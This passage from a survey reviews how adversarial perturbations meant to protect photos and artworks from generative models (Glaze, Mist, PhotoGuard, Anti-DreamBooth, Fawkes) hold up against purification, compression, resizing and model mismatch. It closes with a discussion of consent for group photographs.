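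Purification worked less well on the larger ImageNet pictures. A classifier trained on REM-protected pictures after purification still reached only about half the accuracy of one trained on unprotected pictures. NTGA had hardly protected the ImageNet pictures, and purifying them slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy.

The diffusion model doesn't have to be trained on pictures that closely match the protected ones. With a model trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 83% and 91%. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried a model trained on CIFAR-10 pictures that all carried TAP perturbations. Accuracy fell to between 35% and 76%, and was lowest for TAP, which this model had been trained to reproduce. If most pictures online were protected in the same way, new diffusion models might make poor purifiers, though users could keep running the old ones.

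In a test on faces, 50 of more than 10,000 people protected their photographs at a budget of 16/255. A diffusion model trained on a separate collection of celebrity portraits restored recognition of these people under every protection except SHR, which left large, conspicuous patches on the photographs.

### What AVATAR's theorem proves

Dolatabadi and colleagues also offer a theorem about how close the purified picture comes to the original. Write x for the clean picture, x̄ for the purified version of the protected one, d for the number of pixel values, t* for the number of noising steps and β for the noise variance of the last step. The constant μ can be any positive number. The theorem states that if

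2 · log((2‖δ‖² + 4d) / (μΔ)) ≤ t* · β ≤ μΔ / (4d)

then

average of ‖x̄ − x‖² ≤ 2(μ + 1)Δ

The statement defines Δ as the average of ‖x₀ − x‖², and the proof shows that x₀ is the purifier's output for the clean original. Δ is therefore the purifier's error on an unprotected picture and does not depend on the perturbation.

The condition can hold only if its left side is no larger than its right side, a. Even with no perturbation, the left side is −2 · log a, so a must be at least 0.70. Therefore μΔ is at least 2.8d, and the bound on the error is more than 5.6d. But two pictures with values between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2 at each value, so the squared distance between them is at most 4d, which is the squared distance between a completely black picture and a completely white one. The theorem's guarantee is thus true of any two pictures and provides no information about purification.

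The bound is roughly 250 times as large as the measured error. When Dolatabadi and colleagues purified clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the average PSNR was 22.5 dB, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.022d.

The size of the perturbation hardly affects the condition either. Increasing it from zero to 16/255 raises the left side by only 0.016. The condition gives an amount of noise sufficient for the guarantee, so we can't conclude from it that a larger perturbation would need more.

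Even a much tighter bound would not show whether purification has removed a protection, because squared error is a poor measure of that. A protected picture with a budget of 8/255 has a squared error of at most 0.004d before purification. It is more than five times closer to the original than the typical purified picture, yet the classifier learns almost nothing useful from it.

Dolatabadi and colleagues write in their introduction that it is "impossible" for an owner to have a picture that is both usable and protected. Later they write that it "might not be possible", but even this claims more than the theorem supports. Their experiments are better evidence. As they expected, purification recovered less accuracy as the budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255. But the designers of the seven protections they tested had not tried to resist purification, and DiffUE later kept much of its effect against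 a diffusion-based countermeasure.

### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's reply

Purifying images for a generator is harder in one respect than purifying them for a classifier, which can learn from slightly blurred pictures of cats. A user who wants to copy a painter's style needs the purified images to keep the brushwork.

IMPRESS, a 2023 method, looks for signs of the perturbation instead of adding noise. It is based on the observation that a picture protected with Glaze, which shifts the latent towards another style, changes more than a clean picture does when it passes through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. IMPRESS therefore searches for a small additional change to the picture that lets it pass through with as little alteration as possible. This is meant to make its latent match that of a clean picture too.

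In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) ran the IMPRESS code and objected to how its designers had tested it. The original tests concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom Stable Diffusion can already imitate. A good imitation of Monet after purification may therefore reflect the model's earlier training more than the purified pictures. When the Glaze team used works by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had obvious artefacts. Imitations of smooth styles were also poor, even for the historical painters Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, and purification blurred the texture of unprotected paintings.

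They also criticised the use of CLIP's genre labels to measure success, because a very poor cubist painting still counts as cubist. The Glaze team had stopped using this measure by then.

These objections are reasonable, though Shan and colleagues support them with sample pictures from four artists and report no ratings. Later results support their low opinion of IMPRESS as a tool. In a 2026 comparison on edited photographs using Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID scores were worse with IMPRESS than with no purification for five of six protections.

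### GridPure and models that work on pixels

*Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) introduced GridPure to reduce the damage that purification does to a picture. GridPure divides the picture into smaller pieces, adds a little noise to each and removes it, then reassembles the pieces and blends the result with the previous version. It repeats these steps several times. Light purification changes less of the picture's structure, and working on pieces preserves the resolution.

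The next table shows how much each part of the method contributes on paintings protected with AdvDM. PSNR and LPIPS compare the paintings with the originals. FID measures the pictures a generator produces after fine-tuning on the paintings, so a low value means the protection has failed.

| Processing | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | – | – | 201.9 |
| Protected, not purified | 37.5 | 0.04 | 251.1 |
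| Ordinary diffusion purification | 22.2 | 0.44 | 214.2 |
| Repeated light purification | 23.4 | 0.39 | 211.2 |
| Purification in pieces | 27.1 | 0.08 | 214.7 |
| GridPure | 30.6 | 0.07 | 203.4 |

GridPure brings the FID almost back to the unprotected level, and its purified paintings look much more like the originals than those from ordinary purification.

The results on faces depend heavily on how the user fine-tunes the generator. Without purification, AdvDM at a budget of 8/255 left no detectable face in any picture from a LoRA model if the user also trained the part of the model that processes the prompt. If the user didn't train that part, only 26% of the pictures lacked a face. After GridPure, the share of pictures without a face was 4% in the first case and 10% in the second, close to the figures for clean photographs.

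The researchers also tested an adapted version of the protection, in which they optimised AdvDM perturbations through a simulated purifier to survive purification. On celebrity portraits, the adapted perturbation was weaker even without purification, with an FID of 253 instead of 425. After GridPure, the FID fell to 115, slightly below the 120 for unprotected portraits. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* describes an attack on the full GridPure procedure as almost infeasible because of the memory it would need, so this test covers only the procedure's central component.

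The choice of purifier matters because some diffusion models are much harder to disrupt than others. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) argues that models working directly on pixels resist protective perturbations and can purify images protected in many different ways. Xue and colleagues' attack failed on a pixel model, which is consistent with this. A pixel model has no encoder for the perturbation to corrupt, so it can denoise a protected picture that a latent model would encode incorrectly.

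### Human judges

The dispute over IMPRESS showed the need for a test with living artists and human ratings. Robert Hönig and colleagues provided one in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They protected works by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, using settings chosen for maximum protection. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist and generated pictures from ten prompts.

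Each judge saw two imitations, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. The judge chose the one that better matched the artist's style or, in a separate study, the one of higher quality. If the protection has no effect, judges should pick the imitation based on protected art about half the time. The table shows how often they picked it in the style study.

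| Processing before fine-tuning | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 30.8% | 19.4% |
| Random noise | 31.2% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| An improved version of IMPRESS | 28.6% | 27.8% | 31.6% |
| Diffusion purification | 31.0% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Noise, then diffusion-based enlargement | 44.0% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 52.4% | 51.2% | 53.4% |

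Random noise alone weakened all three protections, but adding a diffusion model built to enlarge noisy pictures brought the figure much closer to 50%. The results for quality were similar. Enlargement worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so the Glaze team's objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to this method.

The last row exaggerates the failure somewhat. Hönig and colleagues chose the best of four imitations after the judges had voted, while the unprotected baseline had only one imitation. A share above 50% therefore doesn't mean protection made the imitations better. But a determined forger would also make several attempts and keep the best, so the comparison is relevant to an artist who wants to know what to expect.

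Even without any processing of the pictures, Glaze did worse than the Glaze team's tests had suggested. Hönig and colleagues calculate that those tests imply a share of at most 10%, against the 31% for style and 22% for quality that they measured themselves. They attribute the gap to a different fine-tuning script. The script they received from the Glaze team also produced poorer imitations of unprotected art, perhaps because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion.

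The judges were paid online workers, whereas the Glaze team had relied mainly on artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part in a study that might expose the weaknesses of tools they used. An artist would probably notice errors that a layperson misses. But many of an artist's customers are laypeople, and the artist can lose work if an imitation satisfies them.

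Glaze 2.0 and a new version of Mist came out after the ratings were complete. Hönig and colleagues tried both on one cartoon-style artist and found that enlargement still gave close imitations, though they judged this from sample pictures rather than ratings. Before publication, they disclosed their methods to the Glaze team, which released Glaze 2.1 to counter them. The update can't protect copies of older pictures that people have already downloaded.

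### LightShed: learning the perturbation

A diffusion purifier learns from ordinary pictures, but Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) also used protected ones in *LightShed*. Because anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, they could produce as many protected examples as they wanted and train a network to recognise the changes these tools make. The project page describes three stages: detecting whether a picture carries a known kind of perturbation, learning its characteristics from examples, and removing it.

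LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms. A developer who had scraped 1,000 Nightshade pictures along with millions of others could expect a detector this accurate to miss fewer than one.

Unlike general diffusion purifiers, LightShed needs examples of the protection, so an owner might evade it by using a tool that nobody else can run. Foerster and colleagues report that a single network can recognise several kinds of perturbation, but this doesn't establish that it would recognise one built on a new principle. They share their code with other researchers only on request and for research purposes.

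### When failure to transfer erases the protection

General-purpose image editors can now replace specialised purifiers. Pleimling and colleagues told four open diffusion models and one commercial OpenAI model simply to remove noise. They ran eight case studies on six schemes, including some watermarks. The newer and larger models removed more, and the method outperformed specialised ones in all four studies that compared them. In a survey on Mist, people preferred the method's results to LightShed's.

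In several of the studies, Pleimling and colleagues reported the best of eight sets of instructions. A user without the original pictures might not choose as well. Their attempt to adapt UnGANable to the purifier failed, as did a similar attempt with a second protection. For future work, they suggest putting perturbations in a picture's broad structure instead of its fine detail.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains why using a different model helps the unauthorised user so much. When a perturbation made for one classifier fails to transfer to another, the second classifier gives the right label but leaves the file unchanged, so the file can still fool the first classifier. An image editor produces a new file. If the perturbation fails to mislead the editor, the editor redraws the picture without the perturbation, and the user can then use the new file with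 the model the owner had protected against.

An owner therefore needs a perturbation that works on every model a picture might pass through, including models that aren't used for the final edit. Someone who enlarges or retouches a photograph in one program before editing it in another might erase the protection by accident.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues built two purifiers to test this. VAE-Trans retrains the encoder to give a noisy picture the same latent as the clean one. EditorClean adds light noise to the picture, then uses a transformer editor to redraw the scene without the noise. They trained both on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with artificial noise, none of them protected.

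They then ran 2,100 edits, using 42 pictures, ten instructions per picture and five masks. The six protections had a budget of 16/255 and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate. One of them, AdvPaint, disrupts the attention layers of editors that fill in masked regions. The table shows the PSNR between edits of the processed pictures and edits of the untouched originals on the same version of Stable Diffusion. A higher value means the user gets closer to the edit the owner wanted to prevent.

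| Protection | Not purified | GridPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.1 |

Each purifier changes even unprotected pictures, so its score for those pictures, in the first row, is the most it could achieve. EditorClean comes within 0.3 dB of that limit for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, so hardly any of their effect remains. PhotoGuard and Mist still lower its score by about 2 dB. At a budget of 8/255, EditorClean scores between 19.4 and 19.7 for all six protections, about the same as for unprotected pictures.

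GridPure scores only 16.6 even on unprotected pictures, so its low scores on protected ones come mostly from damage to the picture, and little of the protection survives. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues attribute EditorClean's lead partly to its different architecture, describing GridPure as based on a Stable Diffusion model. This explanation is doubtful because the published version of GridPure uses a model trained on ImageNet.

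The purified photographs were also useful for personalisation. DreamBooth training on photographs protected with PhotoGuard gave an FID of 201, compared with 142 after EditorClean had purified them and 136 for unprotected photographs. For Mist, purification lowered the FID from 176 to 138.

Using a different model doesn't always defeat the protection. When the user edited the unpurified pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, the PSNR stayed between 13.9 and 15.7 dB, so the perturbations worked about as well as on version 1.5. These versions are probably too closely related for the mismatch to matter. But two transformer editors can be different enough for it to matter. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues recomputed the PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist perturbations on a transformer editor called Step1X-Edit and purified the protected pictures with EditorClean, which is based on another transformer. For Mist,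 the PSNR of the edits rose from 17.7 to 23.0 dB.

They also submitted pictures protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 to commercial and open editors from several companies, including ChatGPT and Gemini. All of these editors produced edits that looked as good as edits of clean pictures, but the evidence is only a few examples. People didn't judge any of the 2,100 main edits either, so the PSNR scores are only indirect evidence of whether a result would be good enough to deceive or harass someone.

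### Designing a fair test

The designers of a protection usually choose which countermeasures to report, and small differences between countermeasures can decide whether the protection appears to work. Mist's designers tested diffusion purification with an old, low-resolution model. The Glaze team found that Glaze survived compression followed by enlargement, but enlarging a compressed picture magnifies the compression artefacts. When Hönig and colleagues added noise instead of compressing the picture before enlarging it, most of the protection disappeared. A fair test should therefore give the finished protection to people who did not design it and let them choose the purifier, the generator and the training script.

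Tests should also let the owner adapt to the purifier. A purifier that defeats perturbations designed in 2023 may not defeat perturbations optimised against it. Attempts to optimise perturbations this way have mostly failed so far, but they covered few protections and had to simplify the purifier to save memory.

Tests on artworks should include artists whose style the generator doesn't already know, and should check that it can imitate them from unprotected pictures. Without that check, a protection can seem effective when the generator is just bad at copying the artist. In Hönig and colleagues' study, the artist who seemed best protected was one whose style the generator copied poorly even without protection.

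Human judges are needed to decide whether an imitation or an edit is convincing, and artists and laypeople may disagree. Ratings from both groups would show whether a protection stops forgeries that could fool customers or only those that another painter would accept. Judges matter less for classifiers, because accuracy on unaltered pictures already measures what the user wants.

Every test also needs two kinds of clean picture for comparison. Untouched originals show what the user could achieve with no protection, and purified originals show how much the purifier itself worsens the results. Without purified originals, a reader could mistake GridPure's blurring for surviving protection, or blame AVATAR's lost accuracy on perturbations that it had removed.

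Results can differ widely between artists, which an average doesn't show. After noise and enlargement, the share of judgements that favoured imitations of Glaze-protected art on style ranged from 30% for one artist to 58% for another. Hönig and colleagues point out that existing tools give artists no way to check where their own work falls in such a range.

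## The assumptions behind protection and how they hold up

A protection can fail even if nobody tries to remove it. Anyone who posts a protected image relies on five assumptions:

1. The unauthorised user receives exactly the pixel values that the owner published.
2. The model that trains on the image or edits it is similar enough to the surrogate for the perturbation to transfer.
3. Every usable image of the person, or in the artist's style, carries a perturbation.
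4. The perturbation will keep working against models and countermeasures that appear after publication.
5. Spoiling the model's output is enough to keep the person or artist from harm.

### The file arrives unaltered

Phones, websites and messaging apps routinely resize and compress pictures. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 100 celebrity portraits. They compressed each protected portrait at JPEG quality 75, then halved its width and height.

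Sun and colleagues tested eight protections against three kinds of misuse. Anti-Forgery and DF-RAP target StarGAN, an older editor that changes features such as hair colour. FaceLock and FaceShield target diffusion-based tools. The other four were tested on Hallo, which turns a portrait and a voice recording into a video of the person speaking. Of these, only Silencer-I targets such videos, and the other three are general-purpose. The table gives the PSNR, in decibels, between the outputs for the protected and clean portraits. A higher value means less protection.

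| Protection | Unprocessed | JPEG only | Halving only | JPEG, then halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 23.9 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DF-RAP | 12.9 | 16.4 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| FaceShield | 21.8 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| FaceLock | 16.6 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| AdvDM, lowering the loss | 16.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Mist | 18.4 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 18.3 | 20.5 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
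| Silencer-I | 19.4 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 22.6 |

DF-RAP lost the most. It was designed to withstand the compression that social networks apply, and it kept much of its effect after JPEG alone, but halving the image size removed that effect. The four protections tested on Hallo also lost much of their effect. Silencer-I is meant to stop the lips from following the voice, yet its lip synchronisation score rose from 4.1 to 6.8 after both steps, about the same as for protections without that aim.

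FaceLock and FaceShield changed by less than 1 dB. Sun and colleagues conclude that pixel perturbations do not hold up well under a sequence of transformations, but that claim is too general for these two methods. For FaceLock, halving alone weakened the protection more than compression followed by halving. There are no figures for unprotected portraits after the same processing, so part of the remaining difference may come from the processing itself.

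FaceLock's protection failed when Sun and colleagues added a restoration step. They compressed the picture, halved its size, rebuilt the face with a free face-restoration network and sharpened the background separately. This raised the PSNR for FaceLock to 21.7 dB and took 1.3 seconds per picture.

Anti-DreamBooth reported a similar weakness in 2023. After compression at quality 70, the share of generated pictures with no detectable face fell from 63% to 19%, and the identity score rose from 0.33 to 0.49, compared with 0.63 for unprotected photographs. Le and colleagues nevertheless called the protection reasonably robust, because the generated pictures still scored badly for image quality.

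### Surviving an unknown resize

Many tests use 512 × 512 pixel images, but people often share photographs of 10 megapixels or more. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, point out that current editors shrink these to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels before encoding them. Each side of a 12-megapixel photograph may shrink by a factor s of between 1.7 and about 7, and the owner doesn't know which.

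A perturbation computed at full size looks much like random noise, so shrinking the image averages most of it away. Reducing the width and height by a factor of s leaves only about 1/s² of the perturbation's energy, or a ninth when s is 3. The owner could instead compute the perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and enlarge it, but then it works well only over a narrow range of sizes. Optimising its average effect over random sizes, as Athalye and colleagues did with other transformations, leaves it weaker at the ends of the range, since the optimiser can raise the average by concentrating on the middle.

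Guo and colleagues' method, SRIM, maximises the effect at whichever size is currently the weakest:

maximise over δ the minimum over s of ‖E(Rₛ(x + δ)) − E(Rₛ(x))‖ / ‖E(Rₛ(x))‖, with the usual budget

Here Rₛ shrinks the photograph by the factor s and E is the encoder. Evaluating every size in every round would take too long, so SRIM sets up a grid of sizes, six for a 12-megapixel photograph, and uses one per round. It picks the sizes with the weakest protection most often. Protecting a 17-megapixel photograph takes about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card, slightly longer than averaging.

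The tests used 160 photographs at a budget of 4/255, with instructions to turn each one into a watercolour or a snowy winter scene. The table shows the LPIPS between edits of the protected and clean photographs at the image size where protection was weakest. A higher value means stronger protection.

| Protection | FLUX.2-klein, 4 billion weights | FLUX.2-dev | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|
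| Mist, computed at one megapixel | 0.097 | – | 0.129 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over sizes | 0.382 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

Most of the improvement over Mist comes from the loss, which pushes the latent away from its true value without aiming at a target. Focusing on the size where protection is weakest adds less. In a smaller test, drawing sizes almost evenly from the grid worked just as well, so including the extreme sizes often enough seems to be what matters.

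SRIM is good evidence that an owner can prepare for resizing, but compression is still a problem. When Guo and colleagues applied JPEG at quality 75 after shrinking the photographs, the worst-case LPIPS fell from 0.398 to 0.150.

### The surrogate resembles the user's model

For many protections, a similar model is one with the same encoder. Three of the editing models in the SRIM tests share an encoder, and the same protected files worked against all three, though the effect was weaker on models with larger denoisers. InstructPix2Pix has a different encoder, so Guo and colleagues computed separate perturbations for it.

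Early results suggested that protection computed on one model would easily transfer to others. Le and colleagues computed Anti-DreamBooth perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned version 2.1 on the protected photographs. The identity score, where lower means better protection, was 0.31, compared with 0.33 when the versions matched. Using three versions as surrogates lowered the score on a fourth, version 2.0, from 0.27 to 0.24. When the user replaced the rare word "sks" with "t@t", the identity score stayed low at 0.30, but the share of pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 34%. The protection also degraded sample pictures from Astria, a commercial personalisation service.

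The model versions in the measured tests are closely related, and protection works much less well against less similar models. Older protections had no effect on SDXL in the tests of the protective diffusion model, and commercial editors produced clean edits of pictures protected with PhotoGuard. In their study of 2,100 edits, Zhao and colleagues found that passing a picture through a different kind of model could erase the perturbation. The owner also never sees what the user's model produced, so she can't tell whether the protection worked.

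### Every available image carries a perturbation

Protection can work even when other people's photographs are unperturbed. In *Unlearnable Examples*, a face classifier trained mostly on clean photographs of other people recognised the protected people only 16% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reduced this to 8% in the same setting, using perturbations that make an existing face classifier mistake each protected person for a specific other person. But both tests perturbed every training photograph of the protected people.

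Le and colleagues tested what happens when an unauthorised user also has clean photographs of the same person by fine-tuning DreamBooth on sets of four photographs, with different mixtures of protected and clean ones. *Location Matters* (2026) repeated the experiment with SEAL, a newer protection that changes only 5% of the pixels. An encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each value in the latent. SEAL searches for the pixels and changes that raise the variance most, which makes the latent less certain, and it avoids clustering the changed pixels around the eyes, nose and mouth.

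| Protected photographs out of four | Anti-DreamBooth, identity score | Anti-DreamBooth, no face detected | SEAL, no face detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 63% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 29% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 8% | 33% |
| 0 | 0.63 | 7% | 0% |

With Anti-DreamBooth, including one unprotected photograph in the set removed a third of the protection's effect on the identity score, and including two removed two-thirds. Le and colleagues describe the protection as still effective when only half the photographs are protected, which somewhat overstates the result. SEAL seems to hold up better, but the two columns come from different collections of faces, and *Location Matters* gives no identity scores for the mixed sets. The paper reports that compression, blurring or resizing removes most of SEAL's protection.

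Unprotected work weakened Glaze less in the tests by Shan and colleagues, though their success rate also counted imitations that were simply bad pictures.

All these experiments also assume that the user trains on whatever photographs he finds. DreamBooth needs only three to five, so someone who finds four unprotected photographs can leave out the protected ones. Protected photographs may be easy to detect. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two face-protection tools, Fawkes and LowKey. It found 99.8% of the protected photographs, and nearly all the photographs it flagged were protected.

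Some unprotected photographs of a person are beyond her control. A friend may post a group picture, or an employer may put her portrait on its website. She may also have posted photographs for years before the protection tool existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected photograph greatly weakened protection against systems that match faces, because one good match is enough to identify someone. They add that a company could collect photographs from before the first such tools appeared.

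Le and colleagues hoped that social networks would one day protect every upload, with lawmakers' support. That would cover pictures a friend posts in the future but not the ones already online. The assumption that every available image is protected is most realistic when no relevant images are online yet, as with an artist about to release work in a new style or a child whose parents have never posted a picture of them.

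### The protection lasts

An owner chooses a perturbation once, whereas anyone who saves the file can try new models on it for years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, people publish photographs with the best perturbations available, and a company adds them to its collection. If the company later finds a training method that resists the perturbations from some early round, it can train on the photographs up to that round and ignore everything newer. Releasing a better protection tool doesn't help, because it can't alter the copies the company already has, and a system trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

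They therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which protections improve in response to better countermeasures. To succeed, a perturbation would have to work against every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

Their experiments used photographs of 530 celebrities. One person at a time protected all the photographs in the system's collection, and the system then tried to identify that person in clean ones. With an older recognition network, it failed 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Newer networks did much better:

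- Fawkes 0.3, from July 2020, substantially affected only the network on which its designers had computed it. People had downloaded the tool 500,000 times by April 2021.
- Fawkes 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors 100% of the time on its new surrogate and worked on several older networks. It failed on MagFace, which had come out a month earlier.
- LowKey, from January 2021, worked on MagFace. But the error rate was only 16% with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. OpenAI had released CLIP in the same month as LowKey.

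Updating Fawkes didn't protect people who had used the old version. When half of a person's photographs were treated with Fawkes 0.3 and half with Fawkes 1.0, the error rate on the newer version's own surrogate was 6% instead of 100%.

To look at a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed perturbations of 16/255 on four object classifiers from about 2015 and tested them on later ones. A classifier from December 2015 labelled 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 49% for the most resistant one from 2018 and 57% for one from 2020. However, several classifiers from 2019 did worse than the best one from 2018.

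A company also doesn't have to wait to overcome the protection. The tools were public, so the researchers ran them on other people's photographs and trained a network to give the protected and clean versions similar descriptions. The error rate for protected people then fell to the average for everyone else.

The argument is strongest for companies that store huge numbers of faces and can return to them whenever recognition improves. It relies on models continuing to change, so it doesn't prove that every perturbation will fail. Newer models aren't immune. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a perturbation for CLIP, but the photographs already online wouldn't have it.

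Lasting protection matters less when the threat is brief. A classmate who wants to humiliate someone this week is unlikely to wait two years for a better editing model. But the photograph may still be online by then, and someone else could use that model to edit it.

### A spoiled output means a protected person

Image protection may sometimes help an editing model follow its instructions. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and clean images. For photographs, they wrote one prompt close to the original caption and one unrelated to it. For example, when the caption described a girl entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy entering a brick house and the unrelated one described two cats on a couch. They also asked for changes of artistic style.

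The table shows how often the edit of the protected picture matched the prompt at least as well as the edit of the clean one. CLIP-S and PAC-S++ are automatic measures of how well a picture fits a text. If protection made no difference, the figures should be around 50%.

| Protection and edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, similar caption | 54% | 62% |
| PhotoGuard, unrelated caption | 62% | 68% |
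| PhotoGuard, new style | 78% | 68% |
| Mist, new style | 54% | 57% |
| Glaze, new style | 54% | 57% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation makes the latent noisier throughout editing. The denoiser replaces noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt. Ordinary random noise also improved the match between the edited image and the prompt, which supports this explanation.

The effect may not extend to other kinds of editing. Choi and colleagues found that PhotoGuard lowered the match when the user masked part of the picture and asked the model to fill in the rest.

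A better match to the prompt doesn't necessarily harm the owner, though. Tang and colleagues count a misuse as successful if the result follows the prompt and also shares content with the original, but their scores measure only the match to the prompt. If someone edits a photograph of a girl and gets a perfect picture of two cats, the edit hasn't harmed the girl. DeContext is even designed to produce edits that follow the text and show no trace of the person. The study is good evidence that protection often fails to ruin the picture, but weaker evidence that it fails to hide the person.

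The opposite result, a damaged picture of a recognisable person, is more worrying because someone who looked only at the damage would think the protection had worked. *Location Matters* includes the version of SDS that lowers the training loss. On one set of faces, protection raised a measure of visible damage from 17 to 41, but the identity score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the detector still found a face in nearly every picture.

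People's judgements show a similar gap. Le and colleagues showed 40 participants six generated pictures of each person and asked how many were of good quality and how many showed the right person. Anti-DreamBooth reduced the average number of good-quality pictures from 4.7 to 0.4 and the average number showing the right person from 3.7 to 1.2, so about one picture in five was still recognisable.

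Whether a degraded picture does harm depends on its purpose. Fake evidence has to look real, and a forged painting has to satisfy a buyer, so visible flaws may be enough to make both fail. A sexual image meant to humiliate someone can still do so if her classmates recognise her, even if the background is full of stripes. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* also notes that a degraded picture still exposes a person who remains recognisable. Yet in many tests, such a picture would count as a success for the protection. In VetoBench, for instance, an edit failed if its flaws made it unconvincing, whether or not the person was recognisable. A test of protection against harassment should therefore report recognisability separately, preferably as judged by people who know the person.

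### Is raising the cost enough?

Defenders of these tools can reply that a protection is useful if it stops casual misuse, even if an expert can remove it in seconds. The PhotoGuard paper claims only to make malicious editing harder. Most people who misuse a photograph may be acting on impulse, with no knowledge of purification, and some will give up if the first few results look wrong.

This standard is reasonable but harder to meet than it sounds. Casual users tend to take whatever file a website gives them and open it in a popular app. If the website's compression has already removed the perturbation, or the app's model was never affected by it, they get around the protection without doing anything extra. The weaknesses that matter most against casual misuse are therefore those that take no effort to exploit. Users who make a small effort also have a time advantage, since Sun and colleagues'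 restoration takes 1.3 seconds, while SRIM takes three minutes to apply.

MIRAGE probably fits the argument best, despite its drawbacks, because it works on popular commercial services and survives compression and resizing.

Watching ordinary people try to edit protected photographs would provide better evidence. Researchers could post protected and unprotected photographs of volunteers on real social networks, download them again and ask participants to make a convincing but harmless edit in half an hour, using any tool they like. They could measure how many participants succeed, how many give up and how much longer the protected photographs take. The volunteers' friends could judge whether the person in each edit is recognisable. Repeating the trial with the same files a year later would show how quickly the benefit fades.

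Averages from such a trial would still hide differences between people. A protection has to work for everyone who relies on it, as *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* points out, whereas a forger may need to succeed with only some artists. Ye and colleagues also found large differences between one person's photographs and another's.

The trial should also test whether owners behave differently once they have the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline will post them because they trust the protection. If enough people do this, the tool could increase misuse even though it makes each attempt harder.

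## Whose consent is at stake

People who trust a protection enough to post a photograph may also be posting pictures of others. Suppose Priya photographs four friends at a birthday dinner and sends them the file. One of the four, Maya, runs a protection tool on it and posts the result. Another, Dan, keeps his face off the internet, and nobody asks him. Maya is the image owner in the sense used so far, because she protects and publishes the image, but that doesn't mean the decision to post it was hers alone to make.

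### Four parties to one photograph

Dan and the others in the picture have the most to lose from a malicious edit. Priya made the photograph and may care about credit or payment. Maya holds the account, so she chooses the site and the licence, and she can delete the post. The fourth party is the people who were not at the dinner but whose images trained the model that Maya's tool runs on.

Research on protection usually leaves out conflicts between these people. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe a single "protector" who owns the image and controls it until release. *Proposing an Interactive Audit Pipeline for Visual Privacy Research* (2021) instead treats a group photograph as something several people can own jointly, and advises researchers that they may need permission from everyone involved.

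In practice, whoever took or "owns" a photograph tends to decide alone. *Speculating About Multi-user Conversational Interfaces and LLMs* (2024) describes a hypothetical chatbot that negotiates between four friends before their picture goes online. One of them doesn't want strangers to see it, so the group agrees to show outsiders a version with that person cropped out. Maya could do the same for Dan. Cropping him out would protect him against every model, whereas a perturbation works against only some.

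She might also just need a reminder. *Imago Obscura* (2025) tested a tool that points out privacy risks in a photograph, which led some participants to think about the other people in their pictures. One remembered that a person in an image they had already shared was particular about privacy, and reconsidered the image.

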